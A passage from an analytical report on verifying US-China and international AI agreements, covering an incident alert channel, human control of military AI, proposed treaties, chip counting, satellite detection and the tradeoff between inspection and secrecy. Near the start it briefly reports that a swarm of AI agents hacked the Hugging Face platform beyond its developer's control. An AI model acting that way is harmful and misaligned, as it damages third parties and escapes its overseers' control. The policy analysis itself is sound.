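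The channel is a loose confidence-building measure. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which AI incidents would justify using it, or what a notice would contain. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and nobody has said whether an incident like that would call for a warning to Beijing. Satellites could often detect the large military exercises that states had to announce under the Helsinki Final Act, so other governments might notice an unannounced one. But if an AI incident like the Hugging Face hack happened inside a closed laboratory in either country, the other government might never learn that it should have been warned.

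Governments also have reasons to stay silent, because a warning would reveal to a rival what a model can do and that its developer lost control of it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could work without strategic trust, because the two countries share the same vulnerabilities. He thinks that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts early in a crisis. These measures would not, however, reveal a violation that a government wanted to hide. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts whether the two governments would use the channel effectively and notes that the plan leaves out private companies, which build the models. Earlier direct lines between the two countries have been unreliable. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed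 the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The alert channel was apparently still a plan in mid-November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement yet of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

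It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no separate session on AI. It reports that Xi called for more communication about AI risks and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Officials may have held the AI round without publicity, but neither government seems to have announced any results.

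Economic officials have led much of this work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI talks as part of wider trade consultations. This gives the dialogue influential sponsors but may also expose it to trade disputes. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. In the same article, Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. He thinks the emphasis on working-level contacts is meant to make the relationship more stable than personal diplomacy could.

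### Human control of military decisions

The November understanding on military AI is even less clear, because the details come from one side. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the summit. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, the drone's choices would break the broad rule but perhaps not the narrow one.

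Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure AI always remains under human control, which is much vaguer and doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Monitoring the understanding would be very difficult. The Soviet Union and the United States could count each other's missile silos from space, but satellites can't show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. An inspector would need to see command software and past orders, which militaries are especially reluctant to show a rival. Even then, the host could change the software after the inspector left. The understanding might still influence how the two militaries design their systems.

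### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain's plan is only a proposal so far. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover topics including human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

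The independent checks come closest to monitoring, though much depends on who does them. If each government appoints its own checkers, other countries still have to trust that government. An international team with access to AI laboratories would be much closer to on-site inspection. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Britain may therefore have to choose between a weak text that everyone accepts and a stronger one among fewer countries.

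| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement on nuclear decisions (2024) | Agreed | None |
| US-China AI dialogue | Agreed in September; no public results from the November round | None, though officials may share testing methods |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed in September; no published rules | Each side reports on itself |
| Human control of military decisions | Agreed according to Bessent; Xinhua's account is vaguer | None announced |
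| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Disclosure and independent checks, with details to negotiate |

### Turning promises into claims that can be checked

A promise to keep humans in control is hard to verify partly because it is vague. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. The Safe AI Forum, a research organisation, published the paper on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. The paper's twelve authors include Chinese, American and European researchers.

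Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The table shows roughly how each might apply to a promise not to train any AI model above an agreed size.

| Approach | What a checker might do | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Send auditors to read a developer's records and question its staff | Auditors may see trade or military secrets |
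| Proof-based | Ask for technical evidence, such as a cryptographic record, that a computation was the one declared | It says nothing about computers that the developer did not declare |
| Infrastructure-based | Watch the chips, data centres and electricity that large-scale training needs | The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work |

Each approach can cover some of the others' gaps. For example, a state might prove exactly what one data centre computed while training a forbidden model at a second, secret site. Satellite images and chip sales records might help others find that site. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had the same problem with undeclared buildings.

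Shih and colleagues write that these mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and work with governments and companies. They see this work as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may need more ambitious measures. They also want research on verification that both countries trust, like the work of the Group of Scientific Experts on nuclear testing. That group had official backing, and a similar one on AI would need governments or companies to give it access to real data centres.

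### A strict agreement from the start

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a far more demanding agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research. Verification is central to the draft because the parties don't trust each other. This makes it closer to Downs's advice to start with strict rules than to the idea of signing first and adding monitoring later. But the coalition would depend on two rivals, while Downs wanted to begin with willing states.

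The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twenty times the threshold for the ban. The draft would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The limit on chips is so low because a state could break the agreement with a small fraction of a large stock. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. If a state could hide and connect 1,600 of them, they would need only 18 days. If a country owned a million such chips and inspectors accounted for 99.8 per cent of them, the missing 2,000 would be enough to break the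 agreement within a month.

This means the parties would have to build the monitoring in a certain order:

1. **Count the chips.** Each government would declare its chips, and inspectors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records.
2. **Gather them in declared places.** Inspectors can watch a few large data centres more easily than thousands of small ones.
3. **Check what the chips compute.** This is the hardest technical step, and it is worth little if many chips are missing from the count.
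4. **Watch the research.** Better methods might let developers build dangerous AI with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on training could become too generous.

An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, explains how the early steps could come before any halt. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development. They could then use it when they decided that a halt was necessary. A government that doubts the danger might accept this preparation more readily than an immediate ban. But it might also agree to count chips and then never agree to the halt, which would still depend on a political decision.

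The draft agreement provides for a stronger response to refused inspections than the other plans do. It allows challenge inspections and "protective actions" against countries whose AI development endangers everyone else. These powers could deter a member from turning inspectors away. But they would make it harder to get countries to sign the agreement, and threatening a nuclear-armed power would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

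### What governments could check now

Governments can begin checking compliance before new technology is ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart conclude that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that more access can often take their place. For example, an inspector inside a data centre can count chips, see how cables connect them and talk to the people who run them.

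These low-technology methods are politically difficult because they can reveal more than whether a party is complying. An inspector might learn how a company arranges its computers or which projects a military considers urgent, whereas a device that reported only whether a training run stayed within the limit would reveal very little else. The methods available now therefore require more trust than those still in development, and governments trust each other least at the start. This could be an argument for waiting, or for signing a modest agreement that funds the development of less intrusive tools.

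*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

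The value of several layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation in a given year. Three independent layers would have a 66 per cent chance of catching it, and six would have an 88 per cent chance. But a government that intimidated its engineers could weaken all three layers that depend on people at once, lowering the six-layer system's chance towards 66 per cent.

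Features built into chips also raise a question of trust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, while American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location. China is also buying fewer of the chips that such features would cover. Reuters reported that Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's more advanced H200 chips while they tried to develop their own. A verification system would probably have to work with Chinese chips too, and engineers from both countries would need to examine it.

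The clearest timetable is still from July 2025, when Harack and colleagues estimated that a robust verification system would take one to three years of intense work. That period begins only when the work does, so the system won't necessarily exist by 2028. Years of talks that don't fund or test any tools may bring verification no closer.

### What would trigger the next step

The US-China incident channel could become more useful without becoming intrusive. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, proposes a coordinating group with several subgroups, introduced in phases. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part, which would address Harjani's complaint about the private sector. The plan also includes consultation and review after an incident. Reviews could expose gaps in what the two sides report, but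 only if the government that suffered the incident is willing to discuss it.

A more cautious option is "AI safety in parallel", which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes as modest and pragmatic in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). As the name suggests, each country would work on making its own AI safer without first agreeing on joint limits. Neither country could then use an agreement as cover while breaking it, but neither would gain any right to check the other.

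The plans differ in what has to happen next and who can stop it. The last column shows what would likely happen in practice if someone refused.

| Plan | Next step | Who decides | If somebody refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agree on contacts and on which incidents to report | The American and Chinese governments | Each side reports what it chooses |
| Manchester Compact | Agree on a text in 2027 | The G20's members, by consensus | Britain weakens the text or continues with fewer countries |
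| Three approaches in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* | Test tools that both countries trust | Governments and the companies that own data centres | Researchers continue without realistic trials |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Accept a count of AI chips | First the United States and China, then other members | Before signature, nothing; afterwards, pressure or protective actions |

Goodwill matters most for the first three plans, since any participant can stop cooperating without breaking a binding promise. A serious AI accident might push governments to take the next step, as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme pushed them to strengthen safeguards. But one country might also blame the other for the accident and end the talks. Setting dates in advance would make the next step depend less on events, but governments would still have to attend the talks.

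Military talks between the United States and China have proved easy to interrupt. IAPS models its dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. IAPS would also adapt the two countries' Defense Policy Coordination Talks to cover military AI. China cancelled meetings under both in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Neither set of talks resumed until 2024.

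## Which conditions would decide the outcome for AI

Weak monitoring developed into inspection under some treaties but not others. Seven conditions seem to account for much of this difference, and AI meets some of them far better than others.

| Condition | Where it mattered before |
|---|---|
| Rivals can monitor without consent | Satellites made SALT I possible |
| A technical body has its own funding | Seismologists designed the test-ban network before the treaty existed |
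| Few governments can block a change | Two governments settled the INF Treaty, while the consensus rule has stalled talks on biological weapons |
| Strong interests want stricter checks | American chemical companies helped design inspections of their own plants |
| A shock exposes cheating | Iraq's hidden nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol |
| Inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets | INF inspectors used x-ray images too coarse to show a missile's design |
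| There is enough time | Europe went from voluntary notices to inspections in eleven years |

### Monitoring that needs no consent

Governments can find another country's large data centres without its permission, because these buildings use a lot of power and have distinctive cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Whether that is good enough depends on how much computation the agreement allows for a training run. MIRI's draft agreement sets the ceiling at 10^24 operations. A data centre that satellites might miss, with about 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would reach that ceiling in about three days. If the ceiling were 10^26 operations, it would need more than nine months.

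Satellites also can't show what a data centre is computing. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, but these uses are easier to tell apart for some technologies than for others. A missile silo has no civilian purpose, whereas a data centre that trains medical models looks the same from above as one that trains cyberweapons.

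Public information about where AI chips are is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owner. New chips are easier to track because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three firms make the fast memory they need. But chips that go missing are hard to find again. Border detectors can pick up nuclear material by its radiation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips give off no such signal.

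For now this condition favours AI, fairly clearly if an agreement covers only the largest training runs. The advantage will probably shrink as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of an enforcement system do.

### A technical body with its own funding

The test-ban network shows that a funded body can monitor effectively without full political commitment. The treaty is still not in force, yet the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests and gives every signatory its complete data. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on cooling the planet with reflective particles, recommends building similar monitoring well before anyone uses that technology.

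Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced anything comparable for AI. Such a body would also have trouble agreeing on what to measure. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check against a standard. But methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A body that counted chips and measured electricity would avoid much of this difficulty.

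Staffing would be expensive, but either government could afford it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare nuclear and chemical inspectors, who earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, with senior engineers at leading AI companies, who may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring 200 engineers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year.

Governments could start with verification tools they already want for other reasons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that might later support an international agreement. One method measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. However, China might distrust a tool that the United States first built to keep chips from reaching China.

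Even with better instruments, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements, not results from seismology. AI does badly on this condition today, but it is probably the easiest one for governments to change, because it needs money more than trust.

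### Few governments with a veto

The United States and China lead in AI, so they could settle a first agreement between themselves. They could also revise it faster than 190 governments could. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting small, with governments overseeing AI laboratories, while preparing an international inspectorate for later.

Having few parties also has a drawback, because either government can end the arrangement alone, as Russia did with inspections under New START. Daley notes that a working system would also need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. If the computing power needed for dangerous AI keeps falling, more countries will be able to build it, and they will have to consent too. The small number of parties favours an early agreement, but perhaps only for a few years.

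### Who wants stricter checks

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it too slow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. But people who want slower progress may still oppose foreign inspectors. AI companies do not yet have a commercial reason to accept inspectors, whereas chemical companies did, because staying out of a treaty threatened their exports.

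The governments' own interests matter more, and those interests depend on what each government expects to gain from being ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Daley thinks both sides could gain from warning each other about large training runs if neither expects a small lead to last. But a government that expects its lead to become decisive has little reason to warn its rival.

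Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If an agreement required both countries to halve their speed of AI development and China secretly ignored it, China would catch up in 14 months. American officials who believe this figure should want strict checks, but they might also decide not to sign. Nobody can be confident whether this condition favors stronger monitoring, because it depends on beliefs about the future that could change with the next generation of models.

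### A shock that exposes cheating

AI will probably cause shocks, but perhaps not the kind that strengthen monitoring. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can do damage, but it broke no international agreement and so exposed no failure of monitoring. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, changed because a member in good standing was found to have deceived its inspectors.

A similar discovery in AI might come too late. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy, so inspectors who find a banned training run after it ends can't undo it by closing the data centre. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

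Governments might also do little about violations they find. In an occasional paper, the American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The quiet American protest over Soviet biological weapons in 1990 fits this claim, but the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty does not.

A political upheaval may open the way instead. The political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a new book that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible (summarised in New Books Network, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, 2026). Gorbachev's rise is one example. Nobody can schedule such an event, so a plan that depends on one relies mostly on luck.

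### Access that does not reveal secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse arms control because inspectors who could detect cheating would also discover a state's weaknesses. This is the transparency-security tradeoff. An arms race is expensive, and both sides would be better off if they agreed to the same balance of power without paying for it. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret, but this doesn't explain why states won't remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

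An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. If we ignore the discounting of future benefits, their condition for deterring a cheat is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, G is what the cheating state would gain from success, and k is what the programme costs. τ is the chance of noticing a programme that has not yet succeeded, and S is the most that the cheating state can lose if caught. In this model, a successful programme is always discovered, because the state would use its new strength to bargain. That may be less true of AI, which a government could use quietly.

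Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting it. If faster technology doubles the programme's chance of success to 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 88 per cent. The monitored state may be unable to allow the access this requires safely, in which case no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

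States don't need inspectors when satellites or spies can meet the first requirement from outside. Otherwise, much depends on what else inspectors would see. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

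The same problem contributed to the Iraq war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons. A government that refuses AI inspectors might be hiding a violation or only protecting other secrets.

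The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site, then realised that it could not safely allow the same inspections at its own sites. A narrower plan made agreement possible. Soviet political leaders had also come to suspect that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

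AI data centres are a difficult case because, as Daley points out, the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector could therefore learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Better AI may make the problem worse by helping analysts combine harmless-looking reports with data on electricity, hiring and chip purchases. They could also keep the reports and learn more from them years later. Governments may therefore be less willing to accept a more capable monitoring system.

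Daley's answer is "filterability", meaning the inspected state can check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

Another answer is to let a third party see the secrets and report only its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a commercial example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which the Chinese government is unlikely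 to do when an American organisation reports on an American company. Coe and Vaynman raise the same difficulty in arms control, where a state may doubt that third-party inspectors are impartial or can keep spies out.

This condition counts against AI more than any other, though better tools could change that. If Coe and Vaynman are right, years of cooperation under a weak first agreement will not by themselves make a government accept inspectors. Either the agreement has to lead to ways of checking that expose fewer secrets, or the two governments have to become less afraid of each other.

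### Speed

AI is improving much faster than treaties usually develop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three.

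| Step | Time | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating New START | About 1 year | 3 |
| Building robust AI verification, as Harack and colleagues estimate | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 10 |
| From the discovery of Iraq's programme to the Additional Protocol | 6 years | 20 |
| From Helsinki's voluntary notices to the Stockholm inspections | 11 years | 37 |
| From SALT I to the INF Treaty | 15 years | 50 |
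| Designing and testing the test-ban network | 20 years | 67 |

We should not expect the trend to continue for 20 years. The lower rows show only that AI could change drastically in the time negotiations normally take.

The estimate has weaknesses, but they do not make the timetable workable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold increase in task length does not always represent the same amount of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

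A more serious objection is that AI does worse on real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that projections based on benchmarks give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI has measured in its own work. At METR's growth rate, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, which would mean that real progress is slower than METR's figure. But even if task lengths doubled only half as fast as METR estimates, they would grow about 32-fold in three years.

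The speed of AI development counts against a gradual approach, and this effect is more certain than those of most other conditions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely lasted since 1997, whereas AI changes every 6 to 24 months. An AI agreement would need almost continuous revision just to keep its monitoring as good as it was at the start.

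### When signing early pays

A simple model shows how much time matters. Suppose strong monitoring arrives at a yearly rate *q* after a weak agreement and *r* without one. A rate of 0.10 means roughly a 10 per cent chance each year. Over *T* years, the expected number of years before strong monitoring arrives is (1 − e^(−qT))/q, so the expected number of strong years is:

T − (1 − e^(−qT))/q

A year of strong monitoring is worth *V*, a year under the weak agreement is worth *w*, and a year with no agreement is worth zero. If the weak agreement shelters enough cheating to be worse than no agreement, *w* is negative.

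If *q* is 0.10 and *r* is 0.05, signing doubles the rate. Over ten years, signing then leads to 3.68 strong years and 6.32 weak ones, while holding out leads to 2.13 strong years. Signing is better if the 1.55 extra strong years do more good than the 6.32 weak years do harm. This is true if *w* is above about −0.24*V*, meaning that each weak year does less than about a quarter as much harm as a strong year does good.

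| Years that matter | Lowest acceptable *w* if signing raises the rate from 0.05 to 0.10 | Lowest acceptable *w* if signing lowers the rate from 0.05 to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.07*V* | +0.03*V* |
| 10 | −0.24*V* | +0.09*V* |
| 30 | −0.64*V* | +0.21*V* |

With only three years, signing is worthwhile only if the weak phase does very little harm, because strong monitoring will probably not arrive in time to make up for it. Over 30 years, a supporter of early agreements can accept a bad start. If the sceptics are right about lock-in (right-hand column), the weak years have to be useful in themselves, though lock-in also does less harm over a short period. With less time, the decision depends more on whether the weak phase is worthwhile in itself and less on which side is right about what comes later.

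Faster work on verification could make up for having less time, because the result depends only on the rates multiplied by the number of years. For three years to give the same threshold as ten, −0.24*V*, the rates would have to rise to about 0.33 with an agreement and 0.17 without one. Harack and colleagues' estimate of one to three years suggests that engineers might work that fast, but governments rarely have.

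The model leaves out a lot, most importantly irreversible harm. Suppose a weak agreement raised the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster was as bad as losing 50 strong years. That would lower *w* by half of *V*, enough to make signing a mistake in the ten-year example. If the agreement reduced the risk by the same amount, *w* would rise by half of *V*. The model also assumes that strong monitoring lasts, which it did not under New START, and that a strong year is worth the same in 2027 as in 2036, when AI may be far more dangerous.

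### What a first agreement could contain

The easiest useful promise would be for each side not to hide large data centres or interfere with the other's satellites. American and Soviet treaties contained similar promises, and this one would protect monitoring that both sides already do. It would not help them monitor small sites, and an army might have good reasons to put its computers underground.

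An agreement could also begin with warnings instead of limits. In Daley's example, each country declares in advance any training run above a certain size and lets the other side monitor it. Neither has to slow down, so a country gains less by cheating and *w* is less likely to be negative. The objection is that a warning doesn't stop anyone from building something dangerous.

A joint technical group with guaranteed funding would do the most to bring about strong monitoring sooner. Daley wants it to test tools in short cycles, unlike the seismologists, who took twenty years. Joint tests would show each side what the other can't detect, so some results would have to stay secret. Governments could also prolong the testing to avoid a decision.

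The agreement would stay current longer if the group could update technical rules, such as the size of training run that countries must declare. But a cautious government may not sign if experts can change its obligations, and with only two parties, no majority could overrule one that refused a change.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, without any government having to make an accusation, because states rarely accuse a violator with a powerful protector. But unusual activity will often be innocent, and every false alarm would expose a laboratory's secrets.

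An expiry date would limit the risk that weak monitoring becomes permanent, as SALT I's five-year term did. Finke suggests limiting training for five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when countries could safely relax the limit. A weaker agreement might need a shorter term. However, companies could spend the last year preparing to race ahead, and opponents of the agreement would know when to lobby against renewing it.

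Finally, the parties could agree on penalties before anyone breaks the rules. Daley suggests starting with stricter inspections and escalating to loss of access to the other country's market. Penalties written in advance leave less to argue about after a violation, but a government that fears losing the whole agreement may still not use them.
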